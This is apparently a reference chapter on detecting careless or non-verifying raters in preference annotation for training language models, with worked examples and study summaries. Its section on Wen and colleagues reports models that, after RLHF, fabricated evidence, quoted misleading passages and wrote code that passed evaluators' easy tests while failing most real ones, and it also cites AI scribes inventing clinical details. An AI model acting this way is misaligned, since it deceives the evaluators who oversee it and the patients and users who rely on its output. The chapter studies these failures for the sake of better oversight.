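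Suppose five raters judge the same 100 pairs. In 80 pairs, the better-written draft is also accurate, and everyone chooses it. In the other 20, the better-written draft contains a fluent fabrication, such as the invented allergy line. Four raters are non-verifying raters, who choose the better-written draft every time. The fifth opens the transcript and chooses the plainer draft in those 20 pairs. The project has shuffled the drafts so that each rater chooses left in half the pairs.

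The fact-checker matches the others on 80 of 100 pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.6. A random clicker would match them on about 50, which gives a kappa of about 0.

| Rater | Matches the majority of the others | Kappa | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each non-verifying rater | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Fact-checker | 80% | 0.6 | 100% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 0 | 50% |

If the project removes everyone below 85 percent, it loses both the random clicker and the fact-checker. The data then look better, because average pairwise agreement rises from 92 percent among the original five raters to 100 percent among the remaining four. But the fact-checker had supplied the only correct labels on the 20 fabricated pairs. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would have no example of a rater rejecting a fabrication.

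Agreement measures conformity, which equals accuracy only when the majority is right. A rater who is always right matches the majority exactly as often as the majority is right, so the fact-checker's 80 percent is the accuracy of the other four. If the group had four fact-checkers and one non-verifying rater, the non-verifying rater would score 80 percent, and the same cutoff would correctly remove that rater. A project can't tell from the choices alone which of these groups it has hired.

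A cut at 70 percent would keep the fact-checker and remove the random clicker, but only because fabrications are fairly rare in this example. If 40 of the 100 pairs contained one, the fact-checker would match the other raters on 60 and fall below the cut. If 50 did, the fact-checker would score the same as someone clicking at random.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

A simple majority gives a random clicker's vote the same weight as anyone else's. Statistical models can do better by estimating the right answers and the raters' reliability together. In outline, the best known of these, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, starts with the majority answers and estimates how often each rater departs from them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

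MACE, a 2013 model, resembles the effort model from the start of this reference. It assumes that a rater who tries always gives the true answer, and that one who doesn't follows a personal habit, such as nearly always clicking "no", instead of flipping a coin (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, *NUTMEG*, 2025).

This works well when careful raters outnumber careless ones and the careless ones err on different items. The careful raters then agree with each other more often, so the software gives them more weight. It fails in the five-rater example. The first step scores the four non-verifying raters at 100 percent and the fact-checker at 80 percent, so the second step reduces the fact-checker's weight and leaves all 20 wrong answers in place. MACE would estimate the fact-checker's θ at about 0.6, the value for someone who clicks at random on four pairs in ten.

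Ivey and colleagues object that such models assume a single correct answer for every item, and so count any minority's views as mistakes. Their model, NUTMEG, uses background information to sort raters into groups and estimates a separate answer for each group. They tested it on simulated data with two answers per item, where 80 percent of raters belonged to a majority group and the rest to a minority. As the groups disagreed on more items, older models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

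The groups don't have to be demographic. A project that logs activity could in principle group raters by whether they usually open the transcript. NUTMEG would then give two answers for the pair with the allergy line, one for each group, so the fact-checker's answer wouldn't be outvoted. But it would treat each answer as valid for its own group, and someone would still have to check the transcript to find out which was right.

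### How well do these methods find real spammers?

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on raters whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers through other quality checks. Such data are scarce because researchers usually discard spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 datasets the team considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 known spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of such work.

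Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters by their average kappa with everyone else, by their MACE score, and by a third agreement-based measure, CrowdTruth, then removed those at the bottom. On the first dataset, the kappa and MACE rankings worked best for removing only the lowest 2 to 4 percent. Beyond that, the researchers removed more genuine raters than spammers. On the second dataset, no method sorted raters more accurately than removing nobody, whatever the cutoff. They recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of raters this way when the goal is to preserve differences of opinion.

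The detection methods struggled because most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. The minority who stood out gave unusually uniform answers, such as repeating the same rating, but the methods were best at catching simulated spammers who clicked at random. Someone who always gives the most popular answer will agree with other raters fairly often without reading anything.

Shuffling the order of the drafts doesn't affect a rater who always picks the longer one. Since the crowd raters in Wu and Aji's experiment preferred longer answers, such a rater might well agree with the majority more often than a careful rater does.

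Raters in both datasets gave opinions, and Fleisig and colleagues worry mainly about losing legitimate minority views. The same ranking would also put a rater near the bottom for being the only one who checked the facts.

### Showing a rater the same pair twice

Self-consistency is how often a rater makes the same choice when the same or an equivalent item comes up again. Liu and colleagues propose it in *How Humans Help LLMs* as an alternative to expert inspection. Measuring it doesn't require deciding which response is better, so a rater who prefers short responses and another who prefers long ones can both score 100 percent.

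Let q be the chance that a rater chooses draft A from a given pair. If the rater's two answers are independent, then

P(same answer twice) = q² + (1 − q)²

The careful rater in the section on gold items was right on 95 percent of clear pairs, so when a clear pair is repeated, that rater gives the same answer 90.5 percent of the time. The half-effort rater, who was right on 72.5 percent, repeats an answer 60 percent of the time, and a random clicker does so 50 percent of the time.

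With 20 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 16 matches, the careful rater passes 96 percent of the time, the half-effort rater about 5 percent and the random clicker less than 1 percent. This check works about as well as 20 gold items and doesn't require establishing the right answers first. Close calls are poor choices for repeats because even a careful rater may choose differently the second time.

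The main practical difficulty is that a rater who remembers the pair can repeat the earlier choice, and an unusual clinic note is easy to remember. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving at least 20 items between the first showing and the second, or moving the second to another session. They recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of a rater's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats before judging the rater. At 5 percent, that takes 300 to 400 items, or 60 to 80 hours of work at twelve minutes a pair.

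Reversing the order of the two responses when an item is repeated makes the repeat harder to recognise. It also exposes raters who always click on the same side, because they choose the opposite response on every repeat. Their self-agreement is then 0 percent, instead of the 100 percent they would score if the order stayed the same.

Using new pairs that follow logically from old ones also avoids the memory problem. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this in theory and leaves the testing to later work. It relies on the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The rater never sees the same pair twice, but each set of three is a weak test, because a random clicker contradicts the principle only a quarter of the time and would contradict their own answer to a repeated pair half the time. The project also needs three responses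 to the same prompt.

People who take a task seriously can give very consistent ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question.

Changing the form of the question has a larger effect. The students who worked for Dsouza and Kovatchev also rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5, at a different time. Their ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice 60 percent of the time, close to the 59 percent agreement between two different students. These figures understate their consistency, because equal ratings implied no preference. Outright reversals occurred in 12 percent of pairs within one student and 19 percent between two students.

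None of these tests catches a rater who doesn't verify what the drafts say. A rater who always prefers the more fluent draft makes the same choice when a pair is repeated or its order is swapped, and never violates transitivity. That rater's self-consistency is 100 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the careful rater.

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. The first, PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains people's scores for chatbot responses. The second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains the 0-to-100 harm ratings mentioned earlier, for which 100 people each scored all 150 prompts.

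Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures sentence similarity to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

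The overall percentages are less convincing, because many of the pairs were not true repeats. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 had responses from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different responses, the person was scoring answers to similar prompts, and one answer may have been better. A robustness table in the same paper reports that 55 percent of a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

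The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from different people rating the same seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of the seven pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. The second is more intrusive, so people who scored it well above the first were making a sensible distinction. The paper's detailed tables show 106 cases in which people scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. All 106 meet the definition of an inconsistent pair, so they appear to make up more than 40 percent of the 240 inconsistent pairs.

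The three remaining pairs give a better estimate because the two versions in each differ only in wording. In these pairs, 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. This estimate still depends on one researcher's judgement that the wording made no difference. On the reactor pair, however, the raters as a group saw one version as worse, giving it an average score of 80, compared with 65 for the other.

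### What happened when the inconsistent raters were left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Using PluriHarms, they repeatedly drew five raters at random for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. They drew from all the raters, then from only the more consistent half, and then from only the less consistent half.

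Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts reached with all raters (11.3 percent). Using only the less consistent half changed another 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7 percent, so the reported figure may combine the two results. The right figure for how many verdicts change when a project removes inconsistent raters seems to be 11.3 percent.

That figure would probably be lower for an ordinary set of prompts. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline cases, and a small change in the average score can easily move a borderline prompt to the other side of 50.

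The measure of consistency in this experiment is also unusual, because it doesn't involve asking anything twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance of the same rater's scores across random prompts

A rater whose scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts gets a value of 1. But Li and colleagues wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Someone who scores every privacy prompt at 90 without noticing the differences would look more consistent than someone who considers each one.

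This may partly explain the earlier finding that the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower. A rater who treats everything in a sensitive theme as very harmful will have a high average and little variation within the theme, so the measure itself may create some of the link between consistency and higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by such measures produces a better reward model.

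### Does inconsistency persist among attentive raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items.

For PluriHarms, the data collection description supports the first part of this. Li and colleagues inserted three attention checks, each telling participants to give a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. They excluded anyone who failed even one, which removed 8 of the 108 participants. Any inconsistency in the dataset therefore comes from the 100 people who passed every check. Someone choosing scores at random would pass all three about 1 percent of the time if every range were as wide as 40 to 60.

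This doesn't show that attention makes no difference, because the remaining raters can't be compared with the eight who failed and were removed. Those eight might have been far more inconsistent. The support for the second part of the claim is also indirect. Participants gave three clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and three clearly harmless ones an average of 7, but we can infer little about any one person from group averages.

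Three checks can also miss lapses in attention. A person who clicks at random on one prompt in five still passes all three about 60 percent of the time. The median participant finished in 65 minutes, which included a long questionnaire, so they spent less than 25 seconds on each prompt.

The results for individual prompts provide better evidence. If random clicking caused most of the large differences, they should be about as common on easy prompts as on hard ones. One of the three equivalent pairs was a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and almost everyone considered it harmless. Only 5 percent of people scored its two versions more than 30 points apart, compared with 22 percent for a pair about software security and 24 percent for the reactor pair. Occasional random clicks can therefore explain only a small part of the large differences.

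Skimming is harder to rule out. A rater can see at a glance that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, but has to read a technical request closely to work out what it asks for. A rater who reacts to a few alarming words might give very different scores to two versions of the reactor request. Ghafouri and colleagues take such differences as a sign that people make up their preferences on the spot, but low effort could equally produce the same scores.

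### Carelessness, unformed opinions or different values

Researchers disagree about what it means when raters contradict each other or themselves. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from signal. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and a project can usually reduce it by correcting the errors or improving the task. Signal comes from tasks that require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and those disagreements are worth recording and studying.

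Ghafouri and colleagues add a third possibility, that the person had no opinion until somebody asked for one. They draw on Philip Converse's finding in the 1960s that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They classified the 44 exact repeats in PRISM whose scores differed widely. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, as with the replies to "Hello". In 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. For instance, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to problems such as confusion or not reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

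The researchers acknowledge that their classification relies on how the content looks to them, since they couldn't observe what the raters were thinking. Quite possibly nobody has a real preference about a greeting, but a person clicking at random would also produce scores of 10, 50 and 100. We learn little from the finding that every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar formula was classified as a lack of preference, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide the category.

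Li and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement reflects differences between people that a project should preserve. They found that people who had seen more toxic material online tended to score prompts as more harmful, while more educated people tended to score them as less harmful. These effects were real but small. Personal traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in scores, or 7 percent when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Traits could not have explained a large share because most of the variation is between prompts, but the background differences the study measured still leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

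Repeated items help explain why raters disagree. If two raters disagree and both change their answers the next time, the likely causes are carelessness and unformed opinions. If both repeat their answers, each has some stable reason for them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters barely changed their own ratings, but the correlation between different raters was only 0.45 for meaning, compared with 0.69 for form. They seem to have had settled but different ideas of what they were rating.

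A stable difference between raters may reflect how they interpret the criteria rather than what they value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and clearer instructions might be enough to make them agree.

The fact-checker also differs consistently from the four non-verifying raters, because only the fact-checker has read the transcript. The difference has nothing to do with values, since all five might say, if asked, that a clinic note should be accurate. Preserving both answers as legitimate points of view would be as much of a mistake as letting the majority decide. Ivey and colleagues mention asking raters to explain their labels and then evaluating the explanations to separate errors from reasonable disagreement. For the allergy line, a project could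 ask the four raters who chose draft A to show where in the transcript the patient says she has no allergies.

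## Do raters who pass the checks still reward fluent fabrication?

Two experiments suggest they often do. In one, raters who had clearly read the responses missed most of the factual errors. In the other, trained and screened evaluators approved many wrong answers that came with a convincing argument. Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and a later reanalysis casts doubt on part of the second. Studies of clinicians who rate AI-written notes add less direct evidence.

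### Attentive raters who missed factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd raters to judge language models' responses to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. The raters were native English speakers on Prolific whose earlier clients had approved all their work. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error, such as factual errors, misstatements of the request and refusals to answer, and was told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

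Some pairs contained a mismatched response, which came from the same model but answered a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97 percent of the time. A random clicker would do so at most half the time, so at most about 6 percent of these scores could have come from random clicking.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the models' tone. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowd raters marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of responses that each group marked, excluding refusals.

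| Instruction to the model | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, authors | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In ordinary responses, the crowd marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the authors did. In assertive responses, it was less than a tenth as often. The crowd also marked more errors in cautious responses than in assertive ones, although the authors found only half as many there. (Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

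The last two columns are closer to the clinic-note project, because raters could find these errors by comparing the response with the request on their screen. For the news summaries, the request included the whole article. The crowd still marked only a third as many ordinary responses as the authors did.

The authors served as the experts and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive response by its tone. Their samples were also small. The percentages correspond to factual errors in about 14 of 57 assertive responses, 12 of 59 ordinary ones and 6 of 48 cautious ones. The gap between crowd and authors was 16 points for ordinary responses and 22 for assertive ones, but about two extra errors in the authors' sample account for most of that difference, so it could be chance. The gap for cautious responses was 5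 points, and the difference between that and the gap for assertive ones is harder to attribute to chance.

Combining the marks may also have made individual raters look worse than they were. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four raters' marks for each response by majority, and the second experiment had a similar design. A rater who was alone in finding an error was outvoted, like the fact-checker in the five-rater example. If each of four raters independently found 30 percent of the errors, the combined marks would include about 22 percent. Individual raters may therefore have found somewhat more errors than the table suggests, but still a minority of those in ordinary responses.

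Agreement on Gwet's AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. A score of 0.64 is weak for an error that raters seldom mark, though Hosking and colleagues call these scores good and note that checking facts takes much more effort than spotting a refusal. Two people who each marked 16 percent of responses at random would also score 0.64. If four such people voted, about 7 percent of responses would end up marked, which is within the 4 to 8 percent range of combined rates in the first experiment. The agreement score therefore can't rule out that raters marked factual errors at random, though it doesn't show that they did.

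Raters marked more factual errors in the mismatched responses, even though an answer to the wrong question is no more likely to contain false statements. The instructions had asked them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression of a response and let it influence their other judgements. Raters may therefore have judged facts from that impression without checking them, which would also help a confident response that contains false claims.

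### From missing an error to rewarding it

A rater can miss an error without preferring the response that contains it, so the overall scores matter too. Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since a good response may seem more assertive. Refusals may also have contributed to the correlation, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, and in the first experiment refusals lowered the overall score more than any other type of error.

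Factual errors lowered the score much less. But this estimate relied on the crowd's own error marks, which the second experiment suggests miss most errors, so it is weak evidence of how much raters would mind a claim they knew was false. Whether raters miss false claims or don't mind them makes little difference for training. If they don't notice the invented allergy line and like confident writing, they will choose draft A.

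### Trained evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues screened their evaluators more thoroughly for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten practice answers, and the researchers removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with the model every time. That left 35. For a programming task, they hired 20 students and kept 10 after removing those who cheated or tested programs too carelessly.

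The Upwork evaluators saw the passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict or $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. They earned $1 to $9 per program, and verdicts that were both correct and confident earned the most.

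Both groups judged a model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced it. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. They had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose these tests to imitate the simple ones people had written in a pilot study.

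| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points in both question-answering setups and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models barely became more accurate. In the first question-answering setup, the evaluators' verdicts after RLHF were less accurate than coin flips. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the results can't be explained by a few gullible people.

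After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. In other cases it quoted misleading parts of the passage, so an evaluator who checked only that the quotation was genuine would still have been misled.

The programmers did check the code by running it, but their tests were few and simple. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators tried but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58 percent, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake. In the clinic-note project, a rater who looked up every dose but nothing else would similarly miss an invented examination.

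### A challenge to the training result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiments. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, according to an AI model that compared the full and shortened versions. The reward model was not given the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward model could only score arguments on whether they sounded convincing.

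Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, using a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed at around 50 percent in the original. They think the published effects are probably much too large to represent ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentioned this.

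The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism is about how readily RLHF teaches a model to argue persuasively for wrong answers, so it doesn't undermine the finding that screened evaluators often approved such answers. A model that makes up evidence about a passage it hasn't fully seen is producing fluent fabrications, and the evaluators approved around two thirds of its wrong answers after RLHF and 41 to 47 percent even before it.

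The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are small and now old. Hosking and colleagues also used Llama 2, along with other models available in 2023. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to spot, so the percentages in either study could be too high or too low for current systems.

### Too little time or too little effort?

Wen's evaluators had too little time to read everything, so "low effort" doesn't describe them well. Their passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. They had three minutes, enough to read less than a fifth of an average passage.

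They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose. The bonus for the question-answering task gave evaluators little reason to work harder, since raising their accuracy from 50 to 60 percent would have earned them only 15 cents more per question. Time on task doesn't prove concentration, but nothing in these records suggests that effort fell.

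Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit, which suggests that more time would have helped the raters. But the study didn't vary the raters' time limit, so we don't know what share of their errors came from lack of time.

The case for low effort is stronger in the Hosking study. Raters who marked errors received 60p per pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than 2.8 minutes. In that time, raters in the second experiment had to read the prompt and two responses, give two overall scores, and make 14 decisions about errors, which left very little time to look anything up. The paper mentions no time limit, so raters could have taken longer, but they would have earned less per hour.

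An annotation project could tell the two explanations apart by giving the same raters more time on some pairs at the same hourly pay. If they then found most of the errors, the original time limit or the piece rate was probably why they had missed them before. If they finished just as quickly and missed as many, they probably weren't trying to verify the responses.

### Clinicians who rate AI-written notes

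Clinicians have more relevant knowledge than crowd raters. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians rated 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from appointments they had conducted. The physicians reported invented information in 11.5 percent of the notes and omissions in 18 percent. One draft wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

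The physicians usually rated a note about four hours after the visit, and their memory of the visit probably helped them catch fabrications that an outside rater would have accepted. But the study did not compare the notes with recordings, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation and reports an estimate that 1.47 percent of sentences in AI-written notes contain invented information. If a note has 20 sentences and inventions occur independently, about a quarter of notes would contain at least one, more than twice the share in which Taylor's physicians reported one. This is only weak evidence that the physicians missed some, because the scribes and the definitions of invented information differed.

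The review also found that clinicians tended to score AI-written notes higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that overall quality scores did not consistently reflect clinical safety. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* reports that physicians and psychologists also gave higher ratings for comprehensibility than for accuracy. These clinicians evidently didn't assume that a readable note must be accurate. But an average over several qualities can still be high when a note contains a dangerous error. If a form has nine questions and a note scores 5 on eight of them and 1 on accuracy, its average is 4.6 out of 5. On the scale Taylor and colleagues used, a note with one invention of the highest severity and no other errors scores 3 out of 4.

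Clinicians don't always prefer the AI's version. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, seven general practitioners rated summaries of simulated patient records and could check them against the full records. They rated the two kinds of summary as similarly accurate and gave the clinicians' summaries slightly higher marks overall (7.39 vs 7.00 out of 10). The comparison was supposed to be blind, but the raters correctly guessed whether AI or a clinician had written each summary about 90 percent of the time.

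Those raters reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Reading a record took a median of seven minutes, so each rater would have needed about three and a half hours to read all 30 assigned records. The study doesn't report how long raters spent on the records, so we can't tell whether they found few errors because there were few or because they didn't read everything.

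Another small study, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, asked 49 health professionals to rate 20 replies to patients. They rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and readable than the doctors', but not significantly more or less accurate. This suggests that good style doesn't always raise accuracy ratings, although 20 replies are too few to rule out a modest effect.

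Outside research settings, some clinicians seem to check very little. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who used AI scribes, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all of it, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or less. Taylor's physicians left 15 percent of 960 notes unedited, but some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show how many went unread.

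Comparing notes with their source gives better evidence than a general rating. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared notes from seven AI scribes with human-validated transcripts and had doctors rate the severity of the errors. Most of the errors were omissions. Comparison with the source can still miss subtle errors that depend on medical judgement. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of eye care, warns that its own review mainly caught obvious discrepancies. For example, a note might recommend a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who needs one in three months and still look reasonable.

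### Why passing one check says little about another skill

A check detects only failures of the skill it tests. A rater who doesn't verify claims can spot a response that doesn't match the prompt as easily as a careful rater can, so the result doesn't help tell them apart.

The ratio of careful to non-verifying raters after a check shows this more precisely:

ratio after = ratio before × P(pass | careful) / P(pass | non-verifying)

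Suppose a project has 60 careful raters and 30 non-verifying ones. If 99 percent of both groups pass an attention check, the ratio of careful to non-verifying raters stays at 2 to 1. Now suppose the project uses ten planted-error items with a pass mark of eight. If careful raters choose the accurate draft 95 percent of the time and non-verifying raters guess, about 99 percent of the careful raters and 5.5 percent of the guessers pass, which raises the ratio to about 36 to 1.

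That example assumes an optimistic accuracy for careful raters. If they choose the accurate draft only 80 percent of the time, 68 percent of them pass. The ratio still improves to about 25 to 1, but the project loses about a third of its careful raters.

An attention check can indirectly reduce the reward for fluent fabrication if raters who don't read carefully also tend not to verify facts. Suppose 30 of 100 raters verify facts, and 10 of the other 70 fail the check. Removing those ten raises the share who verify from 30 to 33 percent. In the Hosking study, though, the raters as a whole did very well on the attention check and still marked far fewer errors than the authors did.

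Adding a question about accuracy doesn't guarantee that raters will check facts. Hosking and colleagues asked raters directly about factual errors and told them to search for evidence. But judging by the researchers' own annotations, a rater who always answered "no factual error" would have been right on about 80 percent of ordinary responses. A project that scored raters on those answers without including enough known errors would give that rater a respectable score.

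Wen and colleagues tested the relevant skill with ten practice items that resembled the real task, but the test was too short to be very selective. Before RLHF, the evaluators gave the right verdict on 57 to 59 percent of the questions, and ten items can hardly distinguish someone at that level from someone guessing at random. The practice round could catch people who agreed with every argument, but it couldn't reliably identify those who were good at finding flaws.

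### Evidence in favour of screening and expertise

Checks that miss raters who don't verify claims can still improve the data. In the 90-rater experiment, people who passed both gold items were also more accurate on other fairly clear pairs. Many preference pairs depend on things a rater can judge by reading, such as whether a response answers the question or follows the requested format. Removing raters who get these wrong is worthwhile even if the remaining raters look nothing up.

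Hosking and colleagues conclude that crowd raters' overall scores reflect most types of error fairly well, with factual errors and misstatements of the request as the main weak points. They also found that when raters had to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores reflected those errors more closely. Drawing raters' attention to errors can therefore change what they reward, at least for the errors they find.

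More skilled people usually find more errors. Wu and Aji's experts penalised false answers much more heavily than their crowd raters did. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But a misheard word often doesn't fit its sentence, whereas a language model's fabrications usually do. Reviewers asked to correct a note also have a clearer reason to look for errors than raters asked which of two notes is better.

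Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with good incentives. Wen's evaluators were trained and earned more for correct verdicts, yet they still approved many wrong answers under tight time limits. Those results don't show how such raters would perform with enough time to consult the source.

### Which checks catch which raters

In the table, "data" means researchers measured the result, sometimes on simulated raters or in a different kind of task. "Reasoning" means the result follows from a calculation or from how the check works. Only one cell in the column for non-verifying raters is based on data, and those data come from a whole pool of raters rather than from people already known not to verify.

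| Check | Random clicker | Non-verifying rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Half pass three two-option checks with one failure allowed, and about 1% pass ten (reasoning) | Passes (data: the Hosking study) | Nearly always passes, with about 1% failing any one check (data: surveys) |
| Gold items on clear pairs | About 5% pass a ten-item test (reasoning) | Passes if style and relevance are enough to find the answer (reasoning) | Nearly always passes if the known answers are right (reasoning) |
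| Planted-error items | About 5% pass a ten-item test (reasoning) | About 5% pass a ten-item test (reasoning) | May fail, since even doctors miss many planted errors (data) |
| Minimum time | Flagged, unless the rater waits before submitting (reasoning) | Passes a low minimum but may fail a high one (reasoning) | Passes a low minimum but may fail a high one on items that are quick to check (reasoning) |
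| Record of opening the transcript | Flagged (reasoning) | Flagged (reasoning) | Passes, unless the log is missing, as for 7% of submissions in one study (data) |
| Agreement with other raters | Usually flagged (data: simulated raters) | Passes if most other raters don't verify (reasoning) | Flagged if most other raters don't verify and fabrications are common enough (reasoning) |
| Self-consistency | Usually flagged after about 20 repeats (reasoning) | Passes (reasoning) | Usually passes on clear pairs (reasoning) |

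## How do raters learn to pass the checks without doing the work?

Most of the pass rates given so far assume that raters treat a check like any other item. But a rater who works on a project for weeks may learn which items are checks, remember the answers, or hear about them from colleagues. Raters can also hand the whole task to a language model. Much of the evidence on these behaviours and the defences against them comes from surveys and image labelling, so it applies only indirectly to preference annotation.

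### Saving effort for suspected checks

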